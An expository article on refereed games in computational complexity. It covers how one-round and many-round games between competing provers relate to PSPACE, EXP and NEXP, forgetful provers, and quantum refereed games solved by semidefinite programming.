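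A protocol with polynomial-time honest provers is unlikely to exist. If one existed, the referee could run both honest provers' programs itself, question them, and reach the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. This would give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in EXP, which nearly all complexity theorists consider impossible.

### Shorter computations

If a computation takes polynomial time, honest provers also need only polynomial time. As in the one-round version, two rival cloud companies could carry out such a computation for a client, but the extra rounds let the client check computations that can't be split into many parallel parts.

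A program that runs for 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, may become a circuit with 2³⁰ layers. In the one-round protocol, the client's work is proportional to the circuit's depth d, so checking the result could take as long as running the program. With six rounds, the depth factor falls from about a billion to 32. The single-prover protocol of 2008 doesn't allow this reduction, because its client also takes d · polylog(s) time.

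The client needs to read the input only if the companies disagree about V_d(z_d), the extension of the input at the secret point. Even then, it can use a few more rounds to avoid reading most of the input. V_d(z_d) is a weighted sum of the input's symbols, so the client can reveal z_d and ask both companies for the sums over the first and second halves of the input. Because they disagree about the total, they must disagree about at least one half. The client repeats this with that half, and after about log₂ n steps the companies disagree about a single symbol, which the client looks up. For an input with a million symbols, this takes 20 steps.

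This connects refereed games to the question of whether P equals NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. A referee could then decide whether a formula with N symbols is satisfiable by exchanging polylog(N) bits with two competing provers who know the formula, and by reading at most polylog(N) symbols of it. Proving that no referee can do this would therefore prove that P differs from NP.

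## What one round can decide, and how an exact threshold changes it

With polynomially many private rounds, the bounded-error and exact-threshold acceptance rules both give EXP, but with a single round they give different classes. A one-round referee with bounded error can decide only problems in PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can estimate the value of any one-round game. A one-round referee with an exact threshold can decide everything in EXP, but its verdict may depend on a difference in value that is far too small to observe.

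### Estimating the value in polynomial memory

A strategy for a one-round game is an exponentially long table of probabilities, which an algorithm with polynomial memory can't store. Feige and Kilian gave an algorithm in 1997 that avoids storing it. As Gutoski describes the algorithm, it guesses the entries one at a time and reads each only once. Savitch's theorem then converts it into a deterministic algorithm that still uses only polynomial memory.

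Freund and Schapire's learning method, now usually called multiplicative weights, gives a simpler algorithm. In the basic form, the player keeps a weight for every complete plan, and the number of repetitions grows with ln N, where N is the number of plans. With 100-bit questions and answers, ln N is about 9 × 10³¹. Gutoski's version instead keeps a separate set of weights for each question.

Let D be the number of possible answers, let π(i) be the probability that the yes-prover receives question i, and choose an accuracy ε of at most 1/2. The algorithm sets every weight w(k, i) to 1, where k is an answer and i a question. It then repeats these steps T times:

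1. For each question i, the yes-prover gives answer k with probability w(k, i) divided by the total weight of all answers to i.
2. For each question j, the no-prover picks the answer that makes rejection most likely against this strategy.
3. For each i and k, the algorithm computes the loss m(k, i). This is the probability that the referee rejects, given that it asked the yes-prover question i and received answer k.
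4. It multiplies w(k, i) by 1 − ε·m(k, i).

At the end, it averages the rejection probabilities from the T repetitions.

For each question, the yes-prover's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed answer by at most

ε + ln D / (εT).

If T is at least ln D / ε², this is at most 2ε. To find the excess for the whole game, one multiplies the excess for each question by π(i) and adds up the results. Since the π(i) add up to 1, the total is still at most 2ε, however many questions there are. (Gutoski's paper includes the factor π(i) in the loss. One has to divide it out before updating the weights, or the weights for rare questions will hardly change.)

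Let v be the value of the game. By the argument that proved the minimax theorem, with the provers' roles swapped, the average rejection probability is between 1 − v and 1 − v + 2ε. With ε = 1/8, subtracting this average from 1 gives an estimate of v that is never too high and at most 1/4 too low. The estimate is at least 5/12 when v ≥ 2/3 and at most 1/3 when v ≤ 1/3, so the algorithm can tell the two cases apart. It needs about 44 repetitions for each bit of the yes-prover's answer, or 4,437 for 100-bit answers.

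In the matching game, the yes-prover starts with equal weights, and the no-prover might reply with 1. The weight of 0 then falls to 7/8, so the yes-prover sends 1 with probability 8/15. The no-prover switches to 0, and the weight of 1 also falls to 7/8, making the weights equal again and restarting the cycle. After 45 repetitions, the average rejection probability is about 0.516, which gives an estimate of 0.484 for the game's value. The true value is 1/2.

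With 100-bit questions and answers there are 2²⁰⁰ weights, again too many to store, so the algorithm recomputes each weight whenever it needs it. A weight after repetition t depends on the no-prover's reply in that repetition. That reply depends on the yes-prover's strategy at the time, which depends on the weights after repetition t − 1, and so on back to the start. At any moment, the memory holds one chain of unfinished calculations with at most 4,437 levels. Each level needs only a few counters and running totals, which the algorithm can round to polynomially many digits. This takes an enormous amount of time, but PSPACE sets no limit on time.

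This is an instance of a theorem Allan Borodin proved in 1977. A parallel algorithm is fast if its circuit has depth polynomial in the logarithm of the input's length. Here the input is the table of the referee's questions and verdicts, which is exponentially long, so the depth is polynomial in n. A depth-first search can evaluate such a circuit in polynomial memory, computing each table entry by running the referee on all its coin strings.

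Together with the one-round protocol that uses secret evaluation points, this shows that one-round games with bounded error decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. A gap of 1/p(n), for some polynomial p, is enough in place of the gap between 1/3 and 2/3, because the number of repetitions needed for a gap of ε grows as 1/ε².

Gutoski developed his version for a more general game, with two provers on each side. The partners may coordinate in any way that is no-signaling, meaning the probabilities of one partner's answers can't depend on the other's question. In the earlier team game, two yes-provers had to give different bits exactly when x₁ and x₂ were both true, and each saw only one variable. No-signaling partners can always win this game, although ordinary partners can't. The first bit can be a fair coin toss, and the second can equal it or differ from it as required. The rules allow this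 because each bit on its own is a fair coin toss, whatever the partner's question.

Gutoski's algorithm handles these teams by letting each team use any joint strategy but penalizing it if one partner's answers depend on the other's question. The penalty is large enough that a team never gains from this dependence. One-round games between two such teams also decide exactly PSPACE, although a referee can decide NEXP with a single team of ordinary partners who can't communicate.

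### A payoff table that evaluates a circuit

In the exact model, the referee must distinguish a value of 1/2 from any value below it. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that this can be as hard as any problem in EXP, even if the referee asks no questions. Fortnow and colleagues later gave a short proof by turning circuit evaluation into a zero-sum game.

One can assume the circuit has only AND and OR gates, because NOT gates can be replaced by giving each wire a partner that carries the opposite value. The yes-prover argues that the circuit outputs 1 by naming one wire and claiming a value for it. The no-prover picks an objection from a fixed list without hearing the claim. A table gives the yes-prover a payoff of 1, 0 or −1 for each combination of claim and objection. If the referee accepts on 1, rejects on −1 and tosses a fair coin on 0, the acceptance probability is 1/2 plus half the average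 payoff.

The smallest interesting circuit has one gate, o = (x or y). If both inputs are 0, the table is as follows, with a column for each claim:

| Objection | x = 1 | x = 0 | y = 1 | y = 0 | o = 1 | o = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x is 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input y is 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The output should be 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| o needs support from x or y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
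| You name x more often than o | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There are six objections like the last one, one for each ordered pair of wires, and they push the yes-prover to name all wires equally often. An AND gate would need two objections in place of the fourth, because a claim that o = 1 needs support from each input separately.

If x were 1, the first objection would penalize the claim x = 0 instead. The yes-prover could then pick a wire at random and state its true value. No objection would have a negative average payoff, and the value of the game would be exactly 1/2.

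When both inputs are 0, the true output is 0, so a yes-prover that makes honest claims loses 1/3 on average to the third objection. It loses less by spreading a lie across the circuit. If it makes the six claims, in the order of the columns, with probabilities 1/14, 4/14, 1/14, 4/14, 3/14 and 1/14, it loses at most 1/14 on average to any objection.

The yes-prover can't reduce the penalty any further. Suppose that no objection carries a penalty of more than δ. By the first two objections, the claims x = 1 and y = 1 each have probability at most δ. By the third, o = 0 has probability at most δ, and by the fourth, o = 1 has probability at most 3δ. The yes-prover therefore names o with probability at most 4δ, and x and y with probability at most 5δ each. These probabilities must add up to 1, so δ is at least 1/14. The value of the game is 1/2 − 1/28.

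### How the margin shrinks

The false claim about o could be three times as likely as each false claim about an input, because o draws support from both inputs. In a deeper circuit, the probability of a false claim can grow in this way at every layer. Suppose each layer between the inputs and the output has two OR gates, and every gate takes both wires of the layer below. False claims can then have probability δ at the inputs, 3δ in the next layer, 7δ in the one after that, and so on. The probability roughly doubles with each layer, so a tiny probability at the inputs can support a substantial one at the output.

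With L layers of gates and both inputs 0, the same calculation gives a value of 1/2 − δ/2, where

δ = 1 / ((2L + 1)·2^(L+1) + 2L).

The last column of the table shows roughly how many independent plays are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to tell this value from 1/2 with error probability at most 1/3.

| Layers of gates | Wires | Distance of the value from 1/2 | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/28 | 1,700 |
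| 2 | 5 | 1/88 | 17,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1/236 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 21 | 1/86,056 | 16 billion |
| 100 | 201 | about 10⁻³³ | 2 × 10⁶⁶ |

Any computer could evaluate the circuit with 201 wires almost instantly, but nobody could find its output by watching the provers play this game.

The construction gives a game for a problem in EXP when it is applied to the circuit for an exponentially long computation. If the circuit has 2²⁰⁰ wires, a wire's name takes only 200 bits, so both provers can still make their moves in short messages. The circuit repeats the same small group of gates throughout, so the referee can quickly work out how the named wires are connected and find the payoff. One message from each prover is therefore enough to decide any problem in EXP under the exact rule. Linear programming shows that one-round games can't decide anything outside EXP.

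The margin may now be doubly exponentially small. If a circuit had 2¹⁰⁰ layers like those in the example, the distance from 1/2 would have about 4 × 10²⁹ zeros after the decimal point.

For games in which the referee asks nothing, Fortnow and colleagues also considered estimating the value to within a fixed percentage, which requires distinguishing 0 from 2⁻ⁿ. They showed that polynomial memory is enough for this. They also showed that it is harder than estimating the value to within a fixed amount, such as 1/6, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a sequence of classes that theorists believe to be distinct) collapses.

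### Why repetition doesn't rescue the exact model

Repeating a game and taking a majority vote is the usual way to make a randomized verdict more reliable. Gutoski and Wu (2010), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, note that this works for RG when the games are played one after another. They require the gap between the two acceptance probabilities to be at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. An exponentially small gap would require exponentially many plays, which a polynomial-time referee has no time to run.

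Playing copies of the game one after another also takes more than one round. The referee could play them in parallel, but each prover would then see all its questions before answering any, and could make its answer in one copy depend on its question in another. The outcomes might no longer be independent. Gutoski and Wu left open whether a majority vote over parallel copies reduces the error in games with few turns. If the gap is at least 1/p(n), a one-round referee can avoid this problem by using a different game. An algorithm with polynomial memory can work out which prover should win the original game, and the provers can then argue about that algorithm's output in the one-round protocol for PSPACE.

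None of this works for the margins in the exact model. An efficient method for turning every exact one-round game into a bounded-error one would put all of EXP in PSPACE. The multiplicative-weights algorithm fails because an exponentially small ε requires exponentially many repetitions, and the chain of unfinished calculations no longer fits in polynomial memory. With polynomially many rounds, exact games can be converted into bounded-error ones. Feigenbaum observed in 1998 that, for provers with perfect recall, whether the exact and bounded-error rules are equivalent seems to depend on the number of rounds.

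The claim that "one round gives EXP" therefore holds only for the exact model. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) states the bounded-error results correctly, but the sources are easy to mix up. In a conference summary of their work, Gutoski and Wu (2012) correctly write that approximating the value of long games is EXP-hard. This follows from Feige and Kilian's many-round protocol, but they credit the result to the papers by Fortnow and Feigenbaum and their colleagues, which prove hardness for the exact value.

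### Between one round and polynomially many

When Gutoski last revised the 2010 paper, in July 2013, nobody knew the exact class for bounded-error games with a constant number of turns, three or more. According to the paper, the question dates back to at least 1997. Three turns are enough for each prover to send an opening message, receive a question and answer it. Gutoski points out that nobody had ruled out that such games could already decide everything in EXP.

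Multiplicative weights fails here because the questions no longer have fixed probabilities. In a one-round game, the question probabilities π(i) add up to 1, which keeps the total error small. Suppose the no-prover opens with a 100-bit message and the referee forwards it to the yes-prover as a question. The no-prover can make any one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions certain, so the error bound for each question must allow for a probability of 1. The bounds then add up to 2¹⁰⁰ times the error for a single question.

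Gutoski and Wu found a large class of games that avoids this problem. In a double interactive proof, the referee first holds its whole conversation with the yes-prover, which can last up to polynomially many rounds. It then questions the no-prover, and these questions may depend on everything the yes-prover said. The referee's questions to the yes-prover can't depend on the no-prover's answers, because the first conversation ends before the second begins. The class of problems that such games decide with bounded error is called DIP, and Gutoski and Wu proved that DIP = PSPACE.

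These games can decide everything in PSPACE, because a referee that ignores the no-prover is left with an ordinary single-prover interactive proof. To show that they can decide nothing more, Gutoski and Wu estimate the value of the game in polynomial memory. Their proof covers quantum referees, which include ordinary referees as a special case.

Gutoski and Wu represent the yes-prover's strategy by a list of snapshots of the referee's memory, one after each reply. A prover can change only the message it sends back, so once the previous snapshot is updated by the referee's own calculation, the next one must match it on the part of the memory that the prover can't change. As in the game between no-signaling teams, the algorithm at first allows lists that break this rule but penalizes every mismatch. They prove that a suitable penalty changes the value by less than any chosen ε, and that the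 algorithm can convert a nearly optimal list into a strategy that obeys the rule.

The algorithm updates the snapshots by multiplicative weights, and each update requires the no-prover's best reply. By then the first conversation is over, so finding this reply means solving a single-prover game that starts from the last snapshot. The algorithm does this by calling itself once per repetition. With k snapshots, S bits of memory and accuracy δ, the number of repetitions is proportional to k⁴S/δ⁴, which is polynomial.

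According to Gutoski and Wu, this was the first polynomial-memory algorithm for games in which one prover reacts to what the other has said. It also shows that the referee can start with either prover and decide the same problems. The definition puts the yes-prover first, but PSPACE stays the same when yes and no answers are swapped.

The result also determines what private channels can achieve without private coins. Suppose the referee sends only random bits and uses no other randomness. Its questions then can't depend on either prover's answers, so it can finish with the yes-prover before turning to the no-prover without changing the game. Public-coin games with private channels are therefore double interactive proofs, and they stay in PSPACE even with polynomially many rounds. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that private coins can always be replaced with public ones when there is a single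 prover, but with two competing provers this is impossible unless PSPACE equals EXP. Private coins on an open transcript don't go beyond PSPACE either, so if the two classes differ, a bounded-error referee needs both private coins and private channels to reach EXP.

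## Provers who forget: the Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor classification

When private coins and private channels limit what each prover can see, a bounded-error referee can decide problems up to EXP. If the yes-prover also forgets its earlier answers, the referee can decide every problem in NEXP, although the proofs for such problems may be exponentially long.

In a 1995 paper, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor asked how the game-theoretic properties of the two provers affect the class of problems a referee can decide. Besides provers with perfect information and provers with perfect recall, they considered provers with imperfect recall, who must answer some questions with partial or no knowledge of earlier rounds.

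The table gives the classification for games with polynomially many rounds, as Feigenbaum and Gutoski report it. Feige and Kilian later proved the bounded-error half of the second row.

| Yes-prover | No-prover | Acceptance rule | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Perfect information | either | PSPACE |
| Perfect recall | Perfect recall | either | EXP |
| Imperfect recall | Perfect information or perfect recall | either | NEXP |
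| Perfect information or perfect recall | Imperfect recall | either | coNEXP |
| Imperfect recall | Imperfect recall | bounded-error | at least EXPᴺᴾ, at most Σ₂ᴱˣᴾ ∩ Π₂ᴱˣᴾ |

A problem is in coNEXP if swapping its yes and no answers gives a problem in NEXP. Nobody knows whether NEXP and coNEXP are equal, so it may matter which prover forgets. The classes in the last row belong to the exponential hierarchy, which extends NEXP the way Σ₂ᴾ and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy extend NP.

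### A forgetful prover as a team

Weakening a prover by taking away its memory makes the referee more powerful, because a lying prover needs to remember its earlier answers to stay consistent with them. An honest prover can work out its answers again from the input.

Li and colleagues explain why a forgetful player is equivalent to a team. Suppose the player never meets the same information set twice in one play, which a referee can ensure by numbering its questions. A team with one member for each information set can then replace the player. The members want the same verdict, but each acts only on what the forgetful player would know at that point. Li and colleagues trace this interpretation to a 1957 paper by John Isbell.

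A forgetful prover can still use a mixed strategy. It picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it throughout, so it remembers the plan even though it forgets the course of play. A team can do the same by agreeing on a random plan before the referee separates its members.

### A check that depends on forgetting

A formula with four clauses shows how a referee can exploit a bad memory:

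(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

Each assignment of truth values breaks exactly one clause, so no assignment satisfies the formula. The yes-prover claims that one does. The referee tests the claim in two rounds and ignores the no-prover:

1. It picks a random clause, shows it to the yes-prover and asks for the values of x and y.
2. It picks x or y at random and asks for that variable's value again.

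The referee accepts if the first answer satisfies the clause and the second answer agrees with the first.

A yes-prover with perfect recall always passes. It invents values that satisfy the clause, then repeats whichever one the referee asks for.

In the second round, a forgetful yes-prover knows only the name of the variable. Its plan for that round is therefore a fixed assignment, for example x = 1 and y = 1. In the first round, it does best to use the same assignment wherever it can:

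| Clause | Best first answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| x or y | x = 1, y = 1 | 1 |
| x or not y | x = 1, y = 1 | 1 |
| not x or y | x = 1, y = 1 | 1 |
| not x or not y | x = 1, y = 0 | 1/2 |

In the last case, the prover has to change one value to satisfy the clause, and the referee notices if it asks about that variable. The prover's average chance of passing is 7/8, and the other three assignments do no better. Choosing a plan at random doesn't help, since a mixture can't beat the best plan in it. Without the formula's last clause, x = 1 and y = 1 would satisfy it, and a forgetful prover could pass every time.

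The check makes the prover answer as if it were reading from a table written before the game. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved in *On the power of multi-prover interactive protocols* (1994) that separated provers are in general equivalent to an oracle, whose answers are fixed in advance. The referee can therefore treat the prover as an exponentially long proof and read any entry by asking for it.

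### From one formula to NEXP

A small circuit can describe a formula with 2ⁿ clauses, and deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NEXP-complete. The same check works for these formulas, because the referee needs only one clause and one variable at a time. With three variables in each clause, a forgetful yes-prover always passes if the formula is satisfiable and passes with probability at most 1 − 1/(3·2ⁿ) if it is not.

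This is already enough for the exact model. The referee can toss a coin before the game and reject if it shows tails, which halves the value. The value is then exactly 1/2 for a satisfiable formula and less for an unsatisfiable one.

The bounded-error rule needs a much larger gap. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund provided one in 1990, when they proved that a referee can decide every problem in NEXP by questioning provers who cooperate but can't communicate. Their referee tests all the clauses together, rather than just one, by asking for values of the assignment's low-degree extension and using the sum-check protocol. Gutoski credits Uriel Feige and László Lovász with showing in 1992 that two provers and one question to each are enough. A forgetful yes-prover can play both parts if it answers the two questions one after the other.

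None of this involves the no-prover. A no-prover with perfect recall could still have made the games more powerful, but the classification shows that it doesn't. To decide such a game, a nondeterministic machine guesses exponentially many plans for the yes-prover, each exponentially long. By Koller and Megiddo's theorem on short mixed strategies, that many plans are enough to match any mixed strategy exactly. The machine then uses a linear program of exponential size to find the best way to mix the guessed plans against the no-prover. This program is like the one for two provers with perfect recall, except that its unknowns for the yes-prover are the probabilities of the guessed plans. It still requires the no-prover to have perfect recall.

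When only the no-prover forgets, the referee can run the same check with the roles reversed. The no-prover claims to have a satisfying assignment, and the referee rejects if the assignment passes. The yes-prover then argues that the formula has no satisfying assignment, which is a typical coNEXP question.

### A prover who remembers a little

In the game with four clauses, a single bit of memory lets the yes-prover always pass the check, although the formula is unsatisfiable. The prover prepares two assignments, one with x = y = 1 and one with x = y = 0. They break different clauses, so at least one satisfies whichever clause the referee picks. The prover uses that assignment in the first round and remembers which one it used.

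The referee can protect itself by running many copies of the check at once. It sends N random clauses in the first round and N variables in the second, and accepts only if the prover passes every copy. Ran Raz proved in 1998 that if a team can't win a single copy of such a game with certainty, its chance of winning all N copies shrinks exponentially with N.

A small memory helps a prover only to a limited extent, because a prover without memory can imitate one with ℓ bits by guessing the bits in advance. The guess is right with probability 2^(−ℓ), so ℓ bits of memory multiply the chance of passing by at most 2^ℓ. Suppose a prover without memory passes N copies with probability at most 2^(−N/100). Then a prover with 1,000 bits passes 110,000 copies with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

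In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026) use repetition to construct, for any polynomial p, a one-round protocol with two provers that decides problems in NEXP even if the provers exchange p(n) bits. A prover who carries p(n) bits from one question to the next is a special case, in which all the communication goes from the first team member to the second.

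The referee's questions must be longer than the memory. If the first prover could pass on its whole question, the second could work out the first prover's answer, and the two would be no more useful to the referee than a single prover. Asadi and colleagues point out that the referee could then decide only problems in PSPACE, the limit for single-prover proofs.

### Two forgetful provers

If both provers forget, the game is a contest between two teams. Gutoski calls the class of problems that such games decide MRG, and he knew of no earlier work on it except the 1995 paper. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor did not find the exact class, but they placed it between two others:

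EXPᴺᴾ ⊆ MRG ⊆ Σ₂ᴱˣᴾ ∩ Π₂ᴱˣᴾ.

EXPᴺᴾ contains the problems that an exponential-time machine can solve with an NP oracle, to which it may send exponentially long queries. In one such problem, a small circuit again describes a formula with 2ⁿ variables, and the task is to decide whether the formula's greatest satisfying assignment, read as a binary number, ends in 1. The machine can find this assignment one bit at a time by using the oracle to check whether any satisfying assignment starts with a given string of bits.

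Two competing teams can settle this question by each presenting an assignment. The referee accepts if the yes-team's assignment satisfies the formula and ends in 1, unless the no-team presents a greater assignment that also satisfies the formula.

Suppose, for example, that the satisfying assignments are 010, 101 and 110. The greatest is 110, which ends in 0, so the answer is no. A lying yes-team could present 101, which satisfies the formula and ends in 1, but the no-team would defeat it with 110. If the true answer is yes, the yes-team presents the greatest satisfying assignment, and the no-team has no greater one to present.

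The assignments are too long to write out, so the referee tests each one by questioning separated team members, as it does for NEXP. To find which assignment is greater, it looks for the first bit on which they differ. It compares the first halves of the two assignments at a secret point of their low-degree extensions. If the values differ, the first difference is almost certainly in the first half, so the referee continues there. Otherwise, it turns to the second half. After n steps, it has narrowed the search from 2ⁿ bits to one.

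The upper bound uses the short lists of plans from Lipton and Young's theorem, which here contain exponentially many plans. Under the bounded-error rule, the answer is yes exactly when some list of plans for the yes-team achieves an average acceptance probability above 1/2 against every plan of the no-team. Because this condition has the form "there is a list such that for every plan", the problem is in Σ₂ᴱˣᴾ, where both the list and the plan may be exponentially long.

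By the minimax theorem, the answer is yes exactly when, for every list of the no-team's plans, the yes-team has a plan that averages above 1/2 against that list. The problem is therefore also in Π₂ᴱˣᴾ.

### How far the classification depends on the details

The 1995 paper left open whether the acceptance rule matters when both provers have perfect recall. Feige and Kilian's theorems show that it matters in a single round but not over polynomially many rounds.

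Feigenbaum concluded in 1998 that no complexity class was known to match a kind of imperfect-information game as robustly as PSPACE matches open games of polynomial length. These open games decide exactly PSPACE under all the variations described earlier, such as replacing one prover with a random player or limiting the referee to reading a few bits. The result for a forgetful yes-prover is also fairly robust, since the class is NEXP under both acceptance rules and two questions are enough.

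Feigenbaum also listed as open whether a random player could replace one of the provers in games of imperfect information without changing the class. If the random player does nothing but send uniformly random bits, known theorems answer much of this question. The referee can toss those coins itself, so only one prover is left:

- If both provers have perfect recall, replacing either one reduces the class from EXP to PSPACE, which is a real loss unless the two are equal.
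- If only the yes-prover forgets, replacing the no-prover leaves the class at NEXP, because the referee could already manage without it. Replacing the yes-prover reduces the class to PSPACE.
- If both provers forget, replacing the no-prover gives NEXP and replacing the yes-prover gives coNEXP. Either change makes the class smaller unless NEXP equals EXPᴺᴾ.

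## Quantum messages and quantum referees

A referee with a quantum computer could exchange quantum states with the provers instead of strings of bits. It could still decide every problem in EXP, because it can measure each message on arrival and run the classical protocol. Gutoski and Watrous proved in 2007 that it can't decide any problem outside EXP with polynomially many rounds. Shorter quantum games are less well understood, and an important question about them was settled only in November 2026.

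### Qubits, mixed states and measurement

The standard measurement of a qubit gives 0 or 1. Suppose one person tosses a fair coin and prepares a qubit as 0 or 1 depending on the result. That qubit is in a mixed state, meaning a probability distribution over quantum states. A second person prepares a qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, written |+⟩. The standard measurement gives 0 half the time for both qubits. Another measurement, which tests whether a qubit is |+⟩ or its opposite, |−⟩, always gives |+⟩ for the superposition but gives each result half the time for the qubit prepared by coin toss.

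A density matrix records everything that measurements can reveal about a state. For m qubits it has 2ᵐ rows and columns. For both states above, the two diagonal entries are 1/2, which are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. The other two entries are 1/2 for the superposition and 0 for the coin toss.

Two qubits can also be entangled. The standard example is an EPR pair, in which both qubits give the same random result under either of these measurements. Each qubit on its own has the density matrix of a coin toss.

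### Short quantum games

Gutoski and Watrous introduced quantum refereed games in 2004 with a protocol in which each prover acts only once. Given two quantum circuits, the referee must decide whether some choice of input states makes their outputs identical or the outputs are almost perfectly distinguishable for every choice, with the promise that one of these is true. This problem is complete for QIP, the class of problems that a quantum referee can decide with a single quantum prover.

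1. The yes-prover sends the referee an input state for each circuit.
2. The referee secretly picks one circuit at random, runs it on its input and sends the output to the no-prover.
3. The no-prover guesses which circuit the referee picked, and the referee rejects if the guess is right.

If the circuits can produce the same output, the yes-prover makes them do so, and the no-prover identifies the circuit correctly only half the time. If they can't, the no-prover can use a measurement that tells the circuits apart whatever the yes-prover sent. Such a measurement exists because the possible outputs of each circuit form a convex set, and a flat boundary separates any two disjoint closed convex sets of states. Gutoski and Watrous turned this boundary into a single measurement that identifies the circuit with probability at least 1/2 + d/4, where d is the smallest distance between the two sets,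 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The referee still accepts true inputs only half the time. To fix this, it plays 20 copies in parallel and rejects only if the no-prover wins all of them. It then rejects a true input with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, even if the no-prover entangles its answers. The chance of accepting a false input, already tiny, grows at most 20-fold.

The 2004 paper gave no upper bound for longer games. Gutoski soon proved that QRG, the class for polynomially many rounds and bounded error, is contained in both NEXP and coNEXP. In *Short Quantum Games*, Gutoski raised the possibility that QRG equals EXP, which would be a strong example of quantum information giving no advantage.

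### A whole strategy in one matrix

For classical games, the upper bound came from a linear program on the game tree. Gutoski and Watrous point out that quantum games have no such tree, because a prover can choose from a continuum of pure strategies and can't observe a quantum message without disturbing it. The natural description of a quantum prover is a list of operations, one per round, each acting on the new message and the prover's private memory. The acceptance probability depends on the product of all these operations, so it isn't linear in them, just as it isn't linear in a classical prover's probabilities for each successive move.

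Their solution was to represent the whole strategy by one matrix that covers only the questions and answers and leaves out the memory. In the simplest case, the referee sends the prover one qubit and gets one back. If the prover returns the qubit unchanged, its matrix is as follows, where the first bit of each label stands for the answer and the second for the question:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
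| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the prover instead measures the qubit and sends back the result, the 1s in the top right and bottom left corners become 0s.

The referee has a matrix of the same size for each verdict. The probability of a verdict is found by multiplying the corresponding entries of the prover's matrix and the referee's matrix for that verdict, then adding the products. Suppose the referee sends |+⟩ and accepts if it gets |+⟩ back. Every entry of its acceptance matrix is 1/4, so the first prover passes with probability 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the second with probability 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. If the referee instead sends 0 and checks for 0, its acceptance matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and 0s elsewhere, and both provers always pass.

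A matrix Q represents a strategy for n rounds exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Q is positive semidefinite, which means that none of its eigenvalues is negative;
- summing over the last answer leaves Qₙ₋₁ ⊗ I, where Qₙ₋₁ represents a strategy for the first n − 1 rounds and I is the identity matrix for the last question.

The second condition ensures that earlier answers don't depend on a question that hasn't arrived yet. In the one-qubit example, summing over the answer means adding the top left and bottom right quarters of the table, which gives the identity matrix.

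These conditions generalize the sequence form. If all the messages are classical, the matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the realization weights. The first condition then means that no weight is negative, and the second means that the weights after each question add up to the weight before it.

### The semidefinite program

Acceptance is now linear in each prover's matrix when the other's is fixed, and both sets of matrices are closed, bounded and convex. The minimax theorem therefore holds for quantum games too. To compute the value, Gutoski and Watrous first build the yes-prover's strategy A into the referee. Let Ω(A) be the resulting matrix for the verdict "reject". They proved that the no-prover's best chance of winning against A is the smallest p for which

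Ω(A) ≤ pQ

holds for some Q that represents a valid strategy on the referee's side. The inequality means that pQ − Ω(A) is positive semidefinite. If the no-prover receives no question and only sends a state, Q has to be the identity, and p is simply the largest eigenvalue of Ω(A).

Like duality in the linear program, this step turns the no-prover's maximization into a minimization. The yes-prover also wants p to be small, so a single program can minimize over A and Q together. To keep the program linear, the product pQ is treated as one unknown matrix, and p is recovered from its size. The result is a semidefinite program, whose unknowns are matrices instead of numbers. The value of the game is 1 − p.

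If a prover and the referee exchange 30 qubits in all, the prover's matrix has 2³⁰ rows, or about a billion. With polynomially many qubits, the semidefinite program has exponential size. The prover's memory doesn't add to the size, because any strategy has an equivalent that stores no more qubits than the prover has exchanged so far. Known algorithms approximate the program's optimum in time polynomial in its size, so an exponential-time machine can distinguish a value of 2/3 from one of 1/3, which proves that QRG lies inside EXP. Since a quantum referee can also run the classical protocol, QRG = RG = EXP.

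### Why opposed provers don't use shared entanglement

The program assumes that the provers choose their strategies independently, but partners who share entanglement can do better. In the earlier team game with two variables and two yes-provers, if the referee picks the variables at random, ordinary partners win at most 75% of the time, while partners who share an EPR pair can win about 85%.

Sharing an entangled pair does not help opposing provers. Suppose the game's value is 7/12 when they share nothing, so the yes-prover can guarantee an acceptance probability of at least 7/12 and the no-prover can hold it to at most 7/12. If they share an entangled pair, the yes-prover can discard its half and play as before. The no-prover's half is then just a random qubit, which it could have prepared itself, so the yes-prover's guarantee still holds. The no-prover can discard its half in the same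 way and keep its own guarantee, so the value is still 7/12.

Quantum computers don't help the provers against a classical referee either. Gutoski and Watrous model such a referee as one that measures every message on arrival, so each prover's strategy reduces to a probability distribution over classical answers.

### One round and one turn

In a one-round quantum game, the referee sends each prover a quantum message and receives a quantum reply. *Parallelized Solution to Semidefinite Programmings in Quantum Complexity Theory* (2010) leaves open whether these games decide exactly PSPACE, as their classical counterparts do. Gutoski and Wu later proved that they do. Their theorem on double interactive proofs covers quantum referees that finish with the yes-prover before turning to the no-prover. It applies to one-round games because neither message depends on a reply, so the referee can wait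 for the yes-prover's reply before sending the no-prover's message.

QRG(1) is harder to characterize. The referee asks no questions, and each prover sends it one quantum state. The class contains QMA, a quantum counterpart of NP in which the proof is a quantum state, because the referee can ignore the no-prover. Rahul Jain and John Watrous proved in *Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* (2008) that QRG(1) is contained in PSPACE. The classical version, RG(1), equals S₂ᴾ, which most theorists believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

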